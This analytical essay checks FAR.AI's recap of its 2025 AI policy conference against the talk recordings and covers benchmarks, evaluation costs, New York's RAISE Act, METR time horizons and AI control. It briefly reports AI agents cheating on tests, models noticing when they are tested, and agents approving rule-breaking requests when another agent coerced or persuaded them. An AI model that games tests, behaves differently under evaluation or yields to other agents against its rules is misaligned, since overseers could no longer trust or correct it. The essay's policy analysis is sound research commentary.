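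In its recap, FAR.AI wrongly called CVE-Bench "the first benchmark for AI agents in cybersecurity." Zhu and colleagues compare it with Cybench, an earlier benchmark that also has 40 tasks, though these come from hacking competitions. Kang claimed more narrowly that his was the first "real-world" benchmark. That is also debatable because, according to the CVE-Bench paper, the same group had already tested 25 real flaws. CVE-Bench added a larger set of flaws, all of critical severity, and allowed several kinds of attack on each site.

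A realistic test for weapons has to cover more than science. In *Sandpaper Socks*, Olivia Shoemaker (2025) of Frontier Design, a company that runs evaluations for AI developers, argued that evaluators fail to imagine what terrorists might do with AI. To illustrate this, she began by asking the audience what they would do with socks made of sandpaper. Most people thought of sanding something, but a group she had worked with the week before, given more time, had invented a cult around wearing them.

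A terrorist group has to avoid the police, reach its target and decide whether a chemical weapon is worth the trouble when easier weapons exist. It might choose a less lethal agent that is easier to hide. A test that covers only the deadliest agents would miss that choice, and a model with ordinary chemistry scores could still be dangerous if it were good at the logistics. Frontier Design therefore pairs scientists with counterterrorism experts, and sometimes with science fiction novelists. Shoemaker could give only hypothetical examples because the work is confidential, so outsiders cannot tell how much the novelists improve the results.

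### The cost of testing early

More realistic evaluations also take more money, time and expertise. In *Policy-Oriented AI Evaluations*, Kevin Wei of RAND, presenting a colleague's slides, ranked evaluations from least to most realistic. Multiple-choice questions come first, followed by free-response questions and then long tasks that a model has to complete largely by itself. The most realistic are trials that compare people who have access to a model with people who don't, to see how much it helps them.

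CVE-Bench is around the middle of the ladder. Running an agent through all 40 tasks costs less than $100, but setting up each task took 5 to 24 hours of skilled work, or 200 to 960 hours in total. The running cost is low partly because agents are limited to 30 steps per task. Newer reasoning models do better the longer they work on a problem, so a test kept cheap this way may underestimate them.

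Ben Cottier of Epoch AI thought this would become a serious problem. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely testing of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Meanwhile, the price of any given level of performance was falling between 9-fold and 900-fold a year. If a capability costs $p_0$ today and its price falls by a factor of $r$ each year, then after $t$ years it costs

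$$p(t) = \frac{p_0}{r^{\,t}}.$$

If an evaluator spends $1 million running a new model on 1,000 hard tasks, each task costs $1,000. A year later, anybody could repeat the whole set for about $111,000 at the slow rate, or $111 a task. At the fast rate, it would cost about $1,100, or just over $1 a task. An evaluator who waits for the lower price saves nearly all the money but loses the early warning, because by then many more people can afford to use the capability.

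How long the warning lasts is very uncertain. A 100-fold fall in price would take about two years at the slow rate and eight months at the fast one, and Cottier said the trend might not continue at such a pace. His prices are also for reaching a certain score on a benchmark, such as a set of PhD-level science questions, and Shoemaker's argument implies that a good score does not amount to a working weapon.

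### New York's RAISE Act

None of these proposals requires developers to test anything. Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York State Assembly, wanted a law that would require testing. The recap quotes Bores, who was expecting his first child, as saying that "with AI, sometimes the world changes completely even during a pregnancy." He argued at the conference that state legislatures can act quickly enough to keep up with AI.

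Bores tested that argument with his own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. He introduced it in March 2025, and both houses of the state legislature passed it on June 12, less than two weeks after the conference. Congress has moved much more slowly on the Chip Security Act, but it can overrule the states. On May 22, 2025, the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, according to a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety. The Senate removed the moratorium that July.

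AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces the text that passed. It covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute to train "frontier" models, meaning very large ones. This is the kind of threshold that Bucknall thought engineers and policymakers have to work out together, because a small change in the definition can bring in many more companies. Under the June text, a developer had to:

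- write a safety plan, including its testing procedure, and publish it with limited redactions;
- keep records of its tests and review the plan every year;
- report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours;
- hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from certain causes such as a biological weapon.

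The attorney general could seek up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one.

The June text did not require audits, although FAR.AI's staff wrote in July that it did. The original bill would have made large developers hire outside auditors, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Open States, a site that tracks legislation, shows that senators amended their version on June 3 and June 9, just after the conference. Bores may therefore have described the bill correctly when he spoke, but both houses had passed the version without audits almost four weeks before the recap appeared. The amendments also removed protections for whistleblowers.

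Without audits, the developer wrote the plan, ran the tests and judged the results. It had to record its tests in enough detail for third parties to repeat them, but the act didn't give third parties access to the model. The attorney general could ask to see the plan with few redactions, but could learn from it only what the developer had promised, not whether its tests were good.

The bill became law on December 19, 2025, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). An amending bill in the New York State Senate soon repealed the June text and replaced it with a new article of the same name, again built around transparency. The final law has no audit requirement either. In May 2026, Senator Andrew Gounardes, who had sponsored the act with Bores, introduced a New York State Senate bill to add "third party verifiers". The developer would hire the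 verifier, who would check whether the developer was following its own safety framework but would not catch weaknesses in the framework itself.

TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* reports that critics said the act could slow innovation and fragment national policy. The first objection is weak because the law applied only to companies with nine-figure computing bills and mostly required them to document and publish what they do. The second is stronger because California and Illinois have passed their own frontier AI laws, so a developer could face different rules in each state. The act's opponents included Leading the Future, a $100 million political fund backed by investors and AI companies, which had chosen Bores's campaign for Congress as its first target, Tech Brew (2025) reported.

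OpenAI's June 2026 blueprint would end the patchwork of state laws by writing the New York, California and Illinois measures into federal law and then barring states from making their own, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026). Developers would have one set of rules, but if Bores is right about the speed of state legislatures, the country would lose its quickest way to update them.

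By September 2026, Bores thought that even the states were too slow. Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026), in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, cited reports of AI agents cheating on tests and hacking companies. The five legislators, from New York, Illinois and California, called on the leading developers to immediately negotiate a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" that third parties could verify. They wanted the companies to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the race for more capable systems, but did not propose a way to measure either. A verifier would need to know at least how much compute each company was using for training and what its unreleased models could do, and companies guard both closely.

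## What the recap reported and how it compares with the recordings

Most of the recap briefly summarizes talks. FAR.AI's staff gave ten speakers a few sentences or bullet points each and another sixteen a single line each. They also drew three lessons. The first was that progress in AI and safety can go together, as Gleave had argued. The second was that engineers and policymakers need each other, and they quoted Mark Beall's hope of ending the divide between Silicon Valley and Capitol Hill. The third was that the conference "demonstrated that viable technical solutions are within reach", since chip tracking and verification protocols were moving from ideas into practice.

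That last lesson is too broad, because a talk can't demonstrate that a solution works. Nvidia's tracking software later supported the claim for location checks. But Aarne had told the audience that protocols for verifying a whole data centre still needed research, and the staff wrote a few lines later that the field "remains underdeveloped". The lesson and the staff's later remark can both be true if a few tools are nearly ready and most are not, but the staff did not say which tools were nearly ready.

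According to its event page, FAR.AI wanted the conference to inspire technical professionals, build networks and prompt new work on technical AI governance. The recap contains no evidence on whether it did. It mentions no agreements or commitments, no survey of participants and no projects funded as a result. This does not mean the conference failed, since networks take time to produce results. But FAR.AI wrote in *Technical Innovations for AI Policy (TIAP) Conference 2026* that it was building on the first event's "success" without giving any measure of it. The best public sign of success is the 2026 speaker list, which includes people from Nvidia and Anthropic, neither of which had a speaker in 2025.

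### Toner's three debates

In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner (2025) of CSET traced the frequent contradictions in news about AI to three questions: whether the current approach to AI will keep working, how much AI can improve AI, and whether AI will remain a tool. For example, on a single day in 2024, the press reported that OpenAI was struggling to improve its models by making them larger, and a well-known sceptic called the company's new reasoning model a breakthrough. The recap lists the three questions but leaves out her arguments on each side.

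In favour of the current approach, Toner said that progress over the past 10 to 15 years had come from many modest improvements, and that researchers at AI companies saw several more to pursue. Against it, she said that models still made things up, could not tell when they were wrong and did not learn from experience on the job. She also thought that developers were getting less out of enlarging *pre-training*, the first phase, in which a model learns to imitate text.

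Progress in pre-training has since sped up, at least at OpenAI. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) discusses OpenAI's figures for how well 13 of its models predict a fixed sample of the company's own code. The measure is log-perplexity, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability a model gave to each piece of text that came next. Lower is better. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year since February 2026, about seven times as fast. The recent trend is short and covers only OpenAI's models on code.

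The unreliability Toner described persists. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two in the title, which lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

Toner's evidence that AI is improving AI was mostly small or informal. Google had used its models to speed up the training of one of them by 1 percent. In informal conversations, junior researchers said AI tools made them 10 to 150 percent more productive, while senior researchers said 2 to 30 percent. If AI could do everything researchers do, each generation of AI might build a better one, faster each time. Toner listed several things that could prevent this: people have to check the AI's work for errors, models may lack the judgment to choose good research directions, and some experiments have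 to take place in the real world.

By late 2026, the measured effect was much larger. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR estimated AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress at Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate.

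Judgment still limited what models could do. Newsroom America reports that when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful. METR (2026), summarizing tests on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, called the model a substantial step up on tasks with checkable answers but thought it unlikely that the model could fully automate AI research.

Toner thought it reasonable to start by viewing AI as a tool, since that is how most technologies work. If that view is right, the main questions are who uses AI and for what. But developers "grow" models instead of assembling them from parts they understand, some models had begun to notice when they were being tested, and companies have strong commercial reasons to build systems that work for long periods without review. She suggested that AI might come to resemble a market or a bureaucracy, which has no mind but keeps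 pursuing something after people stop directing it.

According to *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026), AI companies' own experiments led to cyberattacks in the summer of 2026 on Hugging Face and on government websites in Australia and the United States. MacCarthy and Beier blame badly designed experiments, as an investigator might after an accident with a dangerous machine. The attacks therefore don't prove that AI has stopped being a tool, but they show that its makers can lose control of it before anyone outside the company has used it.

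### Week-long tasks by 2027

Mary Phuong of Google DeepMind spoke about AI control, which means using AI systems in ways that stay safe even if the systems work against their developers. According to the recap, she projected that by 2027 AI agents could do tasks that take a person a week. In the recording, *AI Control* (Phuong, 2025), she gave a slower forecast of eight-hour tasks in 2027 and 32-hour tasks by the end of 2028.

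She was extending a trend that METR had measured, in which the length of tasks that AI could complete doubled every seven months. At that rate, going from 32 hours to a 40-hour working week takes

$$7 \times \log_2\!\left(\frac{40}{32}\right) \approx 2.3\ \text{months},$$

so Phuong's trend would reach a week in early 2029. The recap brought her forecast forward by more than a year.

The mistaken version turned out to be closer to the truth. METR published new measurements on November 20, 2026, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that the length of tasks AI can finish is doubling every 3.6 months. AI had probably passed Phuong's eight hours by March. In *I underestimated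 AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reported an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 66 hours.

These figures, known as time horizons, are for tasks that a model completes about half the time. Toner, who had shown the same chart, pointed out that such a success rate is often too low to be useful. METR's original method fits a curve to each model's results, which can be written as

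$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success on a task that takes a person $t$ hours, $h$ is the time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Suppose that $h$ is 40 hours and $\beta$ is 1. The model would then succeed 80 percent of the time on 10-hour tasks and 90 percent of the time on tasks of about 4.4 hours. For 99 percent, the tasks would have to be as short as 24 minutes.

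The speed of the trend is better established than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data, allowing for uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent, but a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, so a 40-hour horizon could be anywhere from 17 to 92 hours.

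The tests may also differ from ordinary work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares horizons extrapolated from METR's chart with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80 percent success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The comparison uses estimates converted from other test scores, so it does not refute METR's direct measurements, but it does suggest that completing a week-long test task is much easier than doing a week of a researcher's job. AI has beaten Phuong's forecast on METR's tests, but probably not yet on the messier work inside AI companies.

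### Carson's missing answers

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a former congressman and Pentagon official, went through 14 questions about AI policy and offered tentative answers to three. FAR.AI's staff printed the questions in the recap and mentioned that he had offered answers, but did not include them.

In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, Carson (2025) said the United States probably could not power its AI data centres unless the technology became much more efficient. He expected their continuous demand to rise from about 5 gigawatts to between 80 and 100. He estimated that even 80 gigawatts would require the equivalent of 75 reactors like Three Mile Island within five or six years. In the press release, FAR.AI listed "strategies to secure" this power among the conference's concrete proposals. Other speakers proposed hydropower and changes to permitting, but the release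 omits Carson's doubt that the country could find enough power.

His numbers are also hard to reconcile. He put future demand at 200 to 500 terawatt-hours a year, or perhaps more, but 500 terawatt-hours a year is an average of only 57 gigawatts. Building 57 reactors in six years would still be extremely difficult, so the lower figure doesn't change his conclusion. His forecast runs to about 2030, so as of December 2026 it is too early to say whether he was right.

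Asked whether AI will revolutionise warfare, Carson answered "not yet and maybe never". He thought it would help armies digest intelligence but could fail in the chaos of battle, and he compared the drones in Ukraine to a new form of artillery. Armed groups have taken an interest since. Hendrix (2026), in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?*, lists September 2026 headlines about Iran using Anthropic's AI to target American warships and the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, using it to try to build ballistic missiles. The US military also wanted Anthropic's models enough to fight the company over its safeguards, a dispute that speakers discussed at FAR.AI's 2026 conference. This interest does not amount to a revolution in warfare, so Carson could still be right.

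Carson was more definite that policymakers neglect predictive algorithms, which help decide who gets a loan and predict who is likely to reoffend and which parents might abuse their children. He said the evidence suggests that these systems barely do better than people or chance. FAR.AI's own programme did little to correct this, since the talks in its 2026 recap were mostly about chips, language models, AI agents and deepfakes. The closest any of them came to Carson's concern was Reuel's example of an agent that screens people for welfare.

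### Beall's speech

The staff changed Mark Beall's speech more than any other when they condensed it for the recap. Beall, president of the AI Policy Network, spoke about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at most intellectual work. The staff kept his slogan, "protect, promote, prepare", and listed policies under each word, including export controls, less bureaucracy for AI development, and diplomacy with China.

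In the recording of *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) distinguished the economic and military race with China, which he wanted the United States to win, from the race to AGI. He said the AGI race "cannot be won with China—only survived", because neither country knows how to build advanced AI that it can reliably steer. He therefore called for a "grand bargain" and an AGI treaty. He also wanted the government to prepare to nationalise AI development in case it threatened the constitutional order, an idea he knew people on his own libertarian side would hate.

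A reader of the recap would take Beall for a fairly conventional China hawk who also favours talks. The recap leaves out the treaty and nationalisation, which are political measures and fit poorly with an article about how technical tools can spare governments hard choices. FAR.AI was not hiding them, since its summary beside the recording mentions nationalisation.

Beall also said that America had "perhaps" three years, or 1,000 days, before a point of no return. He did not explain how he got that number. In its press release, FAR.AI attributed a "critical 1,000-day window to establish effective governance frameworks" to "speakers" and presented it as a theme of the conference. The 1,000 days end on February 25, 2028, if counted from Beall's speech on May 31, 2025.

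### Missing speakers and errors

The recap covers all but one of the 27 speakers whose talks FAR.AI lists as recordings. It omits Lisa Thiergart of the Institute for Security and Technology, who spoke about protecting data centres and model weights. It also omits the seven listed speakers who have no recording, including the keynote speaker Saif Khan. These seven may have spoken off the record, in which case the recap could not report what they said. Either way, the recap is a better guide to the recordings than to the whole event.

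The recap also contains several errors. The staff misdated the conference to April and called Alex Bores a state senator, although they had correctly placed him in the New York State Assembly in the press release a month earlier. Those errors are harmless, but the ones about Phuong's forecast, audits in the RAISE Act and CVE-Bench matter more because each makes its subject sound more impressive or more urgent than it was. They look like the result of hasty condensing, but readers should check the recording before relying on a claim in the recap.

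No journalist or attendee appears to have published an independent account of the conference, and the confidentiality rules would have made one difficult to write. The recap therefore appears to be the only published account of the sessions FAR.AI did not record.

### The second recap

*Technical Innovations for AI Policy 2026*, which FAR.AI's staff wrote after the second conference, sounds gloomier. It opens with the heading "Governing AI Requires Tools We Don't Yet Have" and says that evaluations, standards and safety frameworks are not keeping pace with what policymakers ask of them.

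This was mostly a change of subject. In 2025, the staff had based their optimism on chip tracking and verification protocols. They were just as confident about hardware in 2026, when they described Foster's location checks as workable and Rizzo's open-source roots of trust as "mature". The complaint about missing tools wasn't new either, since Gleave had made it in his opening speech in 2025.

Some of the 2026 speakers warned that a government could have good tools for checking each model and still fail to prevent harm. Stephen Casper of MIT cited image generators. OpenAI released DALL-E 2 with careful safeguards in April 2022, but four months later Stable Diffusion came out without content filters, and within two days it was the main tool for making non-consensual deepfakes. Patricia Paskov of RAND worried about AI agents that are safe individually but cause harm when they interact. In her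 preliminary tests, agents approved 5 percent of requests that broke their rules. That rose to 11 percent when another agent tried coercion and 14 percent when it tried persuasion.

In other cases, the tools existed but companies or governments had not used them well. Kellin Pelrine of FAR.AI found that Google's Gemini 3 Pro complied with about 90 percent of extreme persuasion requests, such as persuading someone to join ISIS, while several rival models and the later Gemini 3.1 Pro almost never did. Ze Shen Chin of the AI Standards Lab compared two European efforts to write rules for AI. The formal standards process began in 2021 and missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A separate group started work on a code of practice in September 2024 and finished it one day before the relevant obligations took effect in August 2025. Chin blamed the incentives of the people involved, which often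 favour the laxest standard or the slowest process.

The optimism of 2025 looks most premature on verification protocols. The recap described them as moving into practice, but ten months later, researchers at the *AViD Workshop 2026* were still working out which methods work under real conditions. They discussed confidential computing, rerunning a developer's computations, physical sensors, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let a developer prove a statement about a model without revealing the data behind it.
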